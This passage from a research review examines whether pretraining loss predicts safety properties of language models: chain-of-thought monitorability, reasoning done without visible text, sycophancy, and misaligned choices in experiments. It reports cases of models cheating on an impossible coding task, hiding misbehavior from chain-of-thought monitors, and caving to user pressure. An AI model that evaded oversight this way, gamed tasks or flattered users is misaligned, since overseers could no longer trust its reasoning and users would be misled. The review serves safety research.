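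Pretraining and post-training are also getting harder to separate. Developers can put example conversations and worked solutions into the last part of pretraining, and can train the next base model on text that an RL-trained model wrote. The new base model's loss then reflects some of the old model's post-training.

ECI shows how much skill post-training has added, but post-training also shapes how a model treats its users, which ECI doesn't measure. Two models could have the same loss and the same ECI, and one could still flatter users far more because its developer rewarded answers that people liked. To find out how much loss contributes to flattery, a researcher would have to put several base models through the same post-training, then repeat this with a different kind of post-training. Four base models and three kinds of post-training would make 12 finished models. Outsiders can do this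 with small open models, but only developers can do it with the largest ones.

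## Pretraining loss and reasoning without a visible chain of thought

Reinforcement learning taught models to write long chains of thought (CoT) that overseers can read. Reading them helps only while the important reasoning happens in the text. A model's no-CoT capability is how much it can work out without writing any reasoning down. This capability has the clearest trend against pretraining loss of the few safety-relevant properties for which such a trend has been measured.

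### Why overseers read the chain of thought

To answer the question "In what year was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?", a model has to recall that the architect was Jørn Utzon, and then that Utzon was born in 1918. It might write down the name first, or do both steps internally and output only the year.

The architecture limits how many successive steps a model can take internally. The model produces each token by running the text through a fixed stack of layers, so a model with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers' worth of successive operations before it outputs a token. With a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, the sequence of operations can be 1,000 times longer, but any sequence longer than 100 layers' worth has to pass through written tokens, which a person or another model can read.

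In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes a model that was given an impossible coding task and wrote that its planned workaround was "arguably cheating". Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. By this definition, the chain of thought can leave out a lot and still be useful, as long as it contains the information needed for that prediction.

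Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model is doing: the model needs to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, and it may tend to do so on easier ones too. As models become able to do harder tasks without a chain of thought, fewer tasks require written reasoning, and overseers depend more on the model's tendency to write it down anyway.

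### No-CoT capability against perplexity

The main study of this is *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI. They examined how pretraining, architecture, RL and training on model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, two proxies for monitorability. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its own reasoning.

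Base models with lower perplexity led to better no-CoT reasoning, as did some architectural changes. RL and model-generated data could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call no-CoT reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies, but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

OpenAI published the relationship between perplexity and the no-CoT time horizon, according to draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. For the no-CoT version, the model has to answer immediately. Researchers usually estimate a horizon by fitting a curve such as

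$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β is the steepness. With a horizon of 8 minutes and β = 1, a model would succeed on 80% of two-minute tasks, 50% of eight-minute tasks and 20% of 32-minute tasks.

Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, describes the trend as a straight line that implies exponential growth. This matches a formula in which the logarithm of the horizon rises steadily as the loss L falls:

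$$\ln h = a - bL$$

Every fall of a given size in loss then multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

No-CoT capability should follow pretraining loss closely, because a base model has to predict each token without writing out its reasoning first. If a document gives the result of a sum without the working, the model can achieve a low loss on the result only by doing the sum internally. Pretraining loss is therefore partly a measure of no-CoT capability. The benchmark scores of finished models follow loss less closely, because those models can use the long chains of thought that RL taught them.

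The formula also affects how we read trends over time. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the horizon doubles each time loss falls by 0.04. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year before 2026, so a doubling would have taken about 22 months. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, so a doubling would take about three months. Someone who plotted the horizon against release dates up to 2025 and extended the line would have badly underestimated the horizons of 2026 models.

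### The check on open-weight models

draganover's post of December 5, 2026 collects evidence from outside OpenAI that lower base-model perplexity goes with higher no-CoT capability in the finished model. The figures in the rest of this subsection come from Barlark, so they are second-hand, and the site warns that it may occasionally be wrong.

The check covers 25 open-weight models. Their perplexity is estimated from one alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

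Models from different developers differ in training data as well as size, so a strong correlation among 25 of them suggests that the trend holds across some differences in training. It doesn't show that loss is the best predictor, because larger open models usually have lower loss and parameter count might predict no-CoT capability about as well. Testing this would require comparing the two fits on the same 25 models.

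The post also estimates that an unreleased OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes without any visible reasoning, with error bars from 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continues, this time horizon will reach an hour by 2027. That date is sensitive to the error bars, since an hour is two doublings from 15 minutes but only about a quarter of a doubling from 50.

Closed models are harder to test because their public interfaces don't always let users switch reasoning off, and some models reason even when told not to. The post leaves out any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of samples and, for the rest, counts every sample with reasoning as wrong. This makes the scores slightly too low. For example, a model that reasons on 10% of the questions and answers 40% of the others correctly scores 36%. Excluding models could distort the trend more if the excluded models are also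 unusually good or bad at answering without reasoning.

### Astra lies above the earlier line

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Fortune (2026), following a report in The Information, wrote that it uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays the claim that the design resembles one Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited how far the model uses looping.

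According to figures that Barlark reports from draganover's post, GPT-6 Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above the line fitted to earlier models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra is about 8 above it on another. If architecture made no difference to performance once loss was accounted for, both models should lie on that line, within the usual scatter.

OpenAI's own fit includes Astra, so Astra looks as if it is on the trend. An invented example shows how that can happen:

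| Model | Loss | No-CoT horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1 minute |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.4 minutes |
| 3 | 0.92 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 0.90 | 2.8 minutes |
| 5 | 0.88 | 4 minutes |
| 6 (looped) | 0.80 | 45 minutes |

The first five models lie on a line, with the horizon doubling for every 0.04 drop in loss. Extending that line to a loss of 0.80 predicts 16 minutes, and the looped model does almost three times better. A line fitted to all six models predicts about 36 minutes at the same loss, so the looped model hardly stands out, because it is so far from the others that it pulls the fitted line toward it. The second line also overstates the effect of loss, with the horizon doubling for every 0.03 drop.

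A count of standard deviations doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. If the earlier models typically missed the line by half a percentage point of accuracy, 6.6 standard deviations would be about 3 points, but if they typically missed it by two points, it would be about 13. The two figures for Astra also come from different models on different benchmarks, so we can't use them to tell whether the effect of looping grew between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

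Explanations other than looping are possible. The true relationship could bend upward at low loss, in which case an ordinary model would also have ended up above the line. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.115 below GPT-4.5's, which is a long way to extend a trend. Astra may also have had different training data, or its data may have included more of the test questions, which would let it answer them from memory without reasoning.

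Still, looping is probably part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, and looped models in earlier experiments solved more math problems than ordinary models with equal loss. Most likely, no-CoT capability follows loss among models with similar architectures, but a change of architecture can shift capability at every level of loss. If so, the strong form of the claim for loss fails for no-CoT capability, though the weak form may still hold.

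### Depth as a second variable

Since the number of successive operations limits what a model can do before it writes anything, an obvious second variable is that number. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns it into something that companies could report, building on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning an architecture allows without putting it into words. With depth d, the formula could become

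$$\ln h = a - bL + c \ln d$$

Nobody has shown that this particular formula fits. It would at least let researchers plot looped and ordinary models on the same graph, and c would measure how much depth helps at equal loss.

Depth alone may not explain Astra, however. Pachocki said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. In the invented example, the looped model's horizon was 2.8 times as long as expected. If doubling the depth caused all of that increase, the horizon would have to grow as depth to the power 1.5.

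That is possible, because a second pass through the same layers may help more than the same number of new ones. In the Sydney question, the layers that store Utzon's birth year may come before the layer where the model works out the architect's name. An ordinary model then can't use those layers to look up the year, but a looped model passes through them again. If this is how looping helps, two models with equal depth and loss could still differ, and the formula would need to distinguish repeated layers from new ones.

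Raschka doubts that looping caused Astra's shorter and less informative chains of thought. In the article that Wallstreetcn carries in Chinese, Raschka argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less of its reasoning. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to get similar results, and nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer tokens.

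This is a reasonable explanation of shorter chains of thought, but not of good scores with no chain of thought. A model that skips dead ends still has to do the steps that lead to the answer, and in a no-CoT test it does them internally. The refit without Astra is evidence against the broader view that the architecture makes no difference, though it measures a capability and not how informative Astra's written reasoning is.

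### From the proxy to monitorability

No-CoT capability is what a model can do when it isn't allowed to write out its reasoning. In ordinary use, the model may still write down reasoning that it could have done internally, so its no-CoT capability could increase without making it harder to monitor, at least for a while. The proxy also doesn't measure whether the model misbehaves.

There is some direct evidence that monitorability fell as the proxy rose. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card, which reports lower scores than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations. Astra's chain of thought less often contains incriminating information about its misbehavior. But Astra has lower loss than its predecessors, a different architecture and different post-training, and comparing released models can't separate the effects of the three. Raschka also accepts that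 monitorability declined, but sees no evidence that links the decline to looping.

Post-training can change monitorability without changing the pretraining loss. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that controllability rose during RL in Astra-class models and in models fine-tuned on the reasoning of a more controllable model. In March 2026, however, OpenAI had found that controllability was higher in larger models and lower after more post-training. Both results may be right, since they concern different models and training, but they make it hard to assume that more RL has a fixed effect on controllability.

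Training can also make models easier to oversee. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a post-training method that substantially restored monitorability in models where other training had damaged it. In undamaged models, the method improved monitors' predictions on three safety benchmarks. Post-training can therefore raise or lower monitorability while the base model's pretraining loss stays the same, so loss alone can't determine how monitorable a model is. At most, loss could indicate how much a base model tends to reduce monitorability, a tendency that post-training may then weaken or strengthen.

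A decline matters less if overseers have something else to rely on. Barlark reports that Jared Kaplan points to white-box monitors, which inspect a model's internal activations instead of its text. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup of this kind yet, though the company is investing in several other methods.

### Comparison with results by model size

A year before Wang and colleagues' study, OpenAI measured monitorability directly as a function of pretraining compute. It trained a family of models spanning two orders of magnitude of compute, increasing both depth and width, and then trained each one with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.

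The test suite has 13 evaluations. Some of them, for example, add a hint to a question and ask whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Guan and colleagues score a monitor as

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it is looking for and correctly clears 95% of the rest scores 0.76, while one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common the behavior is. If it did, a model would look more or less monitorable just because it misbehaved less often.

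Each model can think for a short or a long time, so the researchers compared monitorability at equal capability, measured by the average pass rate on three hard benchmarks. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A small model that thought for a long time could nearly match a large model that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor. In a hypothetical example, the large model might pass 60% of the tests with a monitorability of 0.45, and the small one 58% with 0.65. OpenAI calls the two lost percentage points and the extra tokens the "monitorability tax".

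OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was far from the trend, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain. In the same work, monitorability changed little over two large RL runs and rose in the early steps.

These results have an advantage over the ones plotted against loss because they measure monitorability directly. But the larger models also had more layers, more training compute and presumably lower loss, so a developer can't tell from the experiment which of these differences made them harder to monitor.

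The difference matters when a developer improves its training recipe. Suppose next year's model has the same number of parameters and layers as this year's but a much lower loss, thanks to better data. A forecast based on loss would predict a longer no-CoT horizon for the new model, while one based on size would predict no change. The developer could also make the loss-based forecast during pretraining, before there is a finished model to test.

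This also matters for the monitorability tax. A developer might switch to a smaller model to keep the reasoning readable, but part of the benefit could disappear if the smaller model was trained on enough text to match the larger one's loss. Researchers could test this by training a small and a large model with the same number of layers to the same loss, putting both through the same RL, and comparing their no-CoT horizons and monitorability. Adding a looped model trained to the same loss would show how much of Astra's deviation comes from looping.

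## Honesty, harmful tendencies and other alignment properties against loss

Pretraining rewards a model for gaining no-CoT capability. Lying, flattering the user and seeking power are tendencies rather than abilities, because they concern what a model does when it could do something else. It isn't obvious that tendencies should follow loss. Whether better prediction leads to more honest answers depends on the text being predicted.

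Suppose someone asks a base model what happens to swallowed chewing gum. A weak model continues with nonsense. A model with lower loss has learned that people often say the gum stays in the stomach for seven years, and repeats that. A model with still lower loss may recognize the style of a medical website and give the correct answer. Truthfulness could therefore fall and then rise as loss decreases.

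### Trends by size and compute

Most studies of tendencies across scale have used parameter count or compute. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models more often repeat the answer a user seems to prefer, a behavior called sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) measured it in Google's PaLM models on questions of opinion. Sycophancy increased by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Instruction tuning increased it in all the models. But within a single family, the trend could equally come from size, compute or loss.

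*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) describes a public contest that found 11 tasks on which larger models do worse, even though overall loss improves predictably with scale. One cause was that models imitate undesirable patterns in their training data. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models, and performance recovered on six of the 11 tasks. A trend can reverse like this just beyond the last model tested, whether it is plotted against loss or any other measure.

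More recent results use compute. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are true) from honesty (whether it sticks to those beliefs under pressure to lie). Across 27 models from five families, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. However, these are finished models with very different post-training, and the paper attributes high honesty scores mostly to design decisions and fine-tuning.

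### Safety benchmarks against a general capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely many safety benchmarks track general ability. They combined 12 ability tests into one score by finding the weighted sum on which the models differ most (the first principal component). This score accounted for 78% of the variation among 27 base models and 71% among 26 chat models. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. Higher always means safer here, and these results are for chat models:

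| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoids stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | doesn't guess from stereotypes | −0.37 | −0.18 |
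| MACHIAVELLI | avoids seeking power in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The first two benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, and they correlate with capability about as strongly as ordinary ability tests correlate with each other. Sycophancy gets worse as capability increases. This correlation is almost the same in base models (−0.66), so post-training can't fully explain it.

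With 26 models, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so the results on bias are compatible with no relationship. Even the correlation for sycophancy leaves more than half of the variation in the models' ranks unexplained.

The trend on TruthfulQA also changed direction between studies. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) mentions earlier work in which models with more parameters gave more false answers on the benchmark. Ren and colleagues found the opposite, with a correlation of 0.70 even in base models. They used a multiple-choice version and newer models, and either could explain the difference.

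Ren and colleagues' capability score is closely related to pretraining loss in base models, but models with equal loss can differ in ability, so correlations with the score only suggest which properties might vary with loss.

### Sycophancy over the course of training

Loss falls throughout pretraining, so a tendency that depends on loss should change along the way. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the path from early pretraining to one released model. They showed each checkpoint a short moral story, such as one about somebody who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They then supplied the assistant's verdict themselves and had the user object. Because some models change their verdict for no reason, they subtracted the rate of change after a neutral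 remark:

$$\text{capitulation} = P(\text{change} \mid \text{objection}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{neutral remark})$$

In K2-Horizon 3.7B, capitulation was present at the first checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over the next 52. In Apertus 8B, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 through 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, again without a trend. It then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 when the developers fine-tuned the model on example conversations. Huang and Cai do not plot loss, but it must have fallen a lot over runs this long, so these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that loss determines sycophancy.

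OLMo-3 7B's capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just as its developers added text containing instructions late in pretraining. Loss often falls quickly at this stage too, because developers lower the learning rate. The jump is therefore weaker evidence against loss as a predictor than the two flat curves are.

Models built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss, but Huang and Cai found that they give in to pressure on different questions. For one version of Tülu-3 8B, they used the released model's answers without pressure to predict which questions would make it give in. Adding the model's previous training stage as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding another model built on the same base removed 19%. Therefore, even if pretraining loss perfectly predicted the average rate of giving in, an auditor could not use it to identify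 which questions to check.

Studies disagree about when capitulation begins. *The Development of Sycophancy* found that it usually begins before post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 checkpoints from five lineages and found it largely absent from base models, although all the base models deferred to a claim in the prompt. The results probably differ because Huang and Cai wrote the first answer themselves, whereas Yao and colleagues tested whether models abandoned their own answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that base models in three families often switched from correct to incorrect answers. In one of these families, SmolLM3, fine-tuning raised the rate from 24.5% to 53.4%. A curve of sycophancy against loss would therefore depend heavily on how the researcher defines sycophancy.

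Few studies relate alignment to any kind of loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) does so for models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It compares different learning schedules and finds no strong case of better alignment at a similar or lower fine-tuning loss. Because it uses fine-tuning loss, it provides little evidence about pretraining loss.

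### Changing the training text

Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed the pretraining text, or how models learned from it, and measured both behavior and general ability.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The best of their five methods was conditional training, in which each sentence of the training text is preceded by a "good" or "bad" marker based on a classifier's score. The finished model is then given the "good" marker to make it produce well-behaved text. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model was slightly more accurate on a reading test than a normally trained model.

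They also measured general ability by how far each model's predictions diverge from those of GPT-3. This is nearly the same as measuring loss. If p stands for GPT-3's probabilities and π for the new model's, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\ln \pi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\ln p(x)]$$

The first term is the new model's total loss on text that GPT-3 wrote, and the second is the same for every model. In the toxicity task, conditional training had the lowest toxicity and the lowest divergence of the five methods. The same network would presumably write offensive text after the "bad" marker. If so, one set of parameters, with one pretraining loss, has two opposite tendencies depending on the marker.

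O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed dangerous knowledge instead. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after deleting documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text to keep the number of tokens the same:

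| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Biothreat-related questions, four options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Biothreat-related questions, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology questions. The filtered models also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it, though they could still use it when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues measured general ability with benchmarks rather than loss, but the small change in those scores suggests that the two models have similar losses on ordinary text.

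O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well against tendencies than against knowledge. A model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique, but it can be rude without any precise knowledge.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested tendencies directly, with models of the same size and a similar amount of text. They generated documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices, such as whether to pass their own goals on to a successor, and behave either well or badly. These made up about 1% of the text for some models. For others, the researchers added them only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which were synthetic. The test presents a situation and two actions, one of them misaligned. The rates are for prompts that tell the model it is an AI:

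| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, base model | After identical post-training | Average of seven ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 0.49 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 31% | 0.48 |
| AI behaving badly, throughout | 51% | 27% | 0.46 |
| AI behaving well, throughout | 9% | 12% | 0.45 |
| AI behaving badly, at the end | 74% | 48% | 0.49 |
| AI behaving well, at the end | 1% | 14% | 0.47 |

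The ability tests are for the models after post-training. The last two models shared their first 550 billion tokens and differed only in synthetic documents that made up less than 0.1% of their training text. One chose the misaligned action 74% of the time and the other 1%, while their average ability scores differed by two points. Tice and colleagues report benchmark scores rather than pretraining loss, so the losses may not have been equal, but a gap large enough to explain this difference in behavior is implausible.

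The documents closely resembled the test questions, which probably makes the effect look stronger than it would be elsewhere. The effect still carried over to questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. Good examples throughout pretraining lowered the misaligned rate on those questions from 40% to 6%, but stories about kind AI characters in ordinary settings barely helped. In the tests, small models only chose between two actions, and each model was trained only once.

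### Why the average loss barely moves

The text that shapes a tendency can be a tiny part of the training data. Suppose ordinary text shows an AI facing a choice like those in the test once every 100,000 tokens, and the AI chooses badly 45% of the time. A model that gives bad behavior the correct probability has an average loss of 0.69 nats at that point, while one that gives it a probability of 9% has a loss of 1.14 nats. Averaged over 100,000 tokens, the difference is 0.0000045 nats per token. The loss of OpenAI's models fell about 5,000 times as much in a typical year before 2026.

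Adding the documents also raises loss slightly if they replace ordinary text. Under the Chinchilla law with its published constants, the loss of a model trained on 500 billion tokens would be about 0.0006 nats higher if it had 1% less text.

The same averaging can hide an ability, as in the earlier arithmetic example. But an ability such as arithmetic lowers the loss wherever text requires it, so training pushes all models toward it, and those with lower loss have learned more of it. A tendency lowers the loss only where the text shows that tendency, so better prediction leads one model to predict a treacherous AI and another a loyal one, depending on their training data.

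Sycophancy may be partly an exception. A base model that predicts text well can infer a user's opinions from small hints, and if conversations in its training text often continue with agreement, it will match those opinions more accurately than a weaker model would. That would explain why sycophancy gets worse with capability even in base models but also varies with the training data.

### Which properties loss could organize

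Loss is most promising as a predictor of properties that are really abilities, such as moral knowledge and avoiding misconceptions. This includes dangerous knowledge, unless developers filter it out of the training data. If they do, loss on general text becomes misleading, and it would be better to measure loss separately on text about biology.

Sycophancy and power-seeking in text games might follow a trend with loss within one training recipe, but the level of the curve probably differs between recipes. Stereotyping and one measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) seem to show little trend. Ren and colleagues found that this calibration measure had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20 in chat models and 0.03 in base models. Loss is least suited to predicting how a model expects an AI to behave, since less than 0.1% of the training text can change that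 expectation almost completely.

This supports giving each property its own curve. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes this for the effort needed to keep a given risk r at a fixed safety target:

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

Here N can be any measure of capability, including parameter count. With an exponent of 1.2, a tenfold increase in capability requires about 16 times the effort. A measure based on loss could serve as N, but changing the training data might also change the constant a, and perhaps the exponent.

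### A test for one property

Sycophancy is a good property to test because it seems to depend on both capability and data. The study would train base models of two sizes on two data mixtures, to two levels of loss, and put all eight through the same post-training. It would then measure how often each model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The results could look like this (all the percentages are invented):

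| Loss, bits per byte | Parameters | Data X | Data Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 billion | 20% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 10 billion | 22% | 33% |
| 0.85 | 1 billion | 31% | 42% |
| 0.85 | 10 billion | 31% | 44% |

At 3.83 bytes per token, the Chinchilla law implies that the small models need about 98 billion training tokens to reach the higher loss and 560 billion to reach the lower one. The large models need about 20 billion and 55 billion. In practice, the two mixtures would need different numbers of tokens. Whether models have equal loss also depends on the test text, so the researchers should match them on a broad collection of texts and check whether the conclusions change with other texts.

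They would then fit a regression:

$$S = a - bL + c\,\log_{10} N + d\,Y$$

S is the rate of giving in, N is the parameter count, and Y is 1 for models trained on Data Y and 0 for the others. In this example, lowering the loss by 0.05 adds 10 points to S, multiplying N by ten adds 1 point, and training on Data Y adds 12 points. If repeated runs with different random seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points, each estimate has a standard error of about 2 points. The effect of parameter count could then be zero, but the effects of loss and data are clear. The strong form of the claim for loss would fail because Data Y changes S even at the same loss.

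Next comes a forecast, which the researchers should publish before they train the models it concerns. Two models with 10 billion parameters each would reach a loss of 0.80, which takes about 230 billion tokens. Suppose that they turn out to give in 43% of the time with Data X and 52% with Data Y:

| Forecast based on | Data X | Data Y | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 32.5% | 32.5% | 15 points |
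| Compute | 46% | 46% | 4.5 points |
| Loss | 47% | 47% | 4.5 points |
| Loss and data | 41% | 53% | 1.5 points |

Loss is a better predictor than parameter count here but no better than compute, because the example assumes both mixtures need the same number of tokens. To separate loss from compute, the study should include a recipe that reaches the same loss with much less compute, for example through a better optimizer.

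The most accurate forecast requires knowing the effect of the data. A developer with a new mixture could estimate this effect by training a small model on the mixture and giving it the same post-training. This works if the curves for different mixtures are parallel. Measurements at a few more levels of loss would show whether they are, and might also reveal a reversal like those on the inverse-scaling tasks.

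Such a study is affordable. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, including post-training. The ten models here would together take about twice as much pretraining compute, so training three seeds of each might cost around $200,000. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs with different seeds and includes stereotype tests, can help estimate the noise.

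Researchers could use public checkpoints to practice matching models by loss. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports nearly equal losses for two Pythia models. The 160-million-parameter model reaches 4.707 after 4.2 billion tokens, and the 70-million-parameter model reaches 4.728 after 8.4 billion. They score 71.6% and 72.0%, respectively, on a grammar test. These models are too weak to hold a conversation, so they can't replace the main study.

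### Why the same post-training can act differently

Identical post-training removes one difference between models, but its effect still depends on the base model. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining initially had a misalignment rate of 51%, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After both received the same post-training, its rate fell to 27%, while the ordinary model's fell only to 41%. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. The two models with the lowest initial rates got worse, which they attribute to safety examples that mostly covered misuse by people rather than power-seeking by AI.

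Part of the reason is that when fine-tuning teaches a model to produce a certain token, the gradient on that token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. The gradient is ten times larger for a base model that gives the token a probability of 0.5 than for one that gives it 0.95. The same examples therefore change the two models by different amounts, and the changes can generalize differently to situations the examples don't cover.

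Pretraining can also affect how widely behavior learned in fine-tuning generalizes. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained small models on artificial tasks with varying shares of misaligned examples, then fine-tuned them on a narrow kind of misalignment. On harder tasks, the misalignment spread to other areas only when the pretraining data had included enough misaligned examples.

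Matching models on loss also means that the small ones are trained for longer relative to their size. At a loss of 0.90, the small models in the proposed study have about 98 training tokens per parameter and the large ones have two. The OLMo-1B experiments suggest that models become more sensitive to fine-tuning as pretraining continues. If so, the same post-training could change the small models more, and an apparent effect of size might be an effect of longer training.

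"The same post-training" is also ambiguous. Because the best learning rate usually depends on model size, it could mean identical settings for every model or settings tuned for each one, and ideally researchers would try both. They should also measure sycophancy before and after post-training, with a prompt format that base models can follow. If the base models fall on one curve of sycophancy against loss and the post-trained models don't, the difference arose in post-training. If base models with equal loss already differ in sycophancy, the cause lies in pretraining, and changing the post-training may hide the difference without removing it.

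## Limits on AI development set by loss or by compute

A researcher can use whichever measure gives the clearest curve, but lawmakers need a number that outsiders can check, and so do companies that want to slow AI development together. Until late 2026 that number was nearly always training compute.

### How compute became the legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, take steps to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The count covers fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data as well as pretraining. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心.

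Compute suits a law because the developer knows it before training starts and outsiders can estimate it from the hardware. Suppose an analyst learns that a company ran 20,000 chips for 90 days, that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training runs typically achieve 40% of that speed. The total is

$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 6.2 \times 10^{25}$$

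Even if this estimate is off by a factor of two, the model is well over the EU's threshold. Nobody can estimate a model's loss nearly as confidently from its developer's chips and electricity use.

These laws impose extra duties above a compute threshold, but none of them forbids a company to train a larger model. The threshold can be fairly crude, because a developer whose harmless model crosses it only has to do some testing and paperwork. A ceiling on development has to be more accurate, since a company might give up billions of dollars to stay below it.

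Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that such rules largely assume that scaling up pretraining is the way to more capable AI. Caputo saw growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching a limit, while companies turned to reasoning at the time of use. Companies did turn to reasoning, but pretraining had not reached a limit, since the pretraining losses of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell faster in 2026 than before.

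Developers now need less compute for the same result, which has done more to weaken the thresholds. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the startup Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro in September 2026 with about 50 times less compute. Magic used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations, around half of GPT-3's training compute. It then used ten times as much compute, about a sixth of the EU's threshold, and beat every publicly available open base model on perplexity.

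Most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fall below the American thresholds. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This would help only for a while, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

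### Effective compute

Effective compute keeps the unit and corrects for the recipe. It is the compute that a fixed reference recipe would need to reach the same loss. A developer calculates it in four steps:

1. Train models of increasing size with the reference recipe.
2. Fit a curve of their loss against compute.
3. Measure the new model's loss on the same text.
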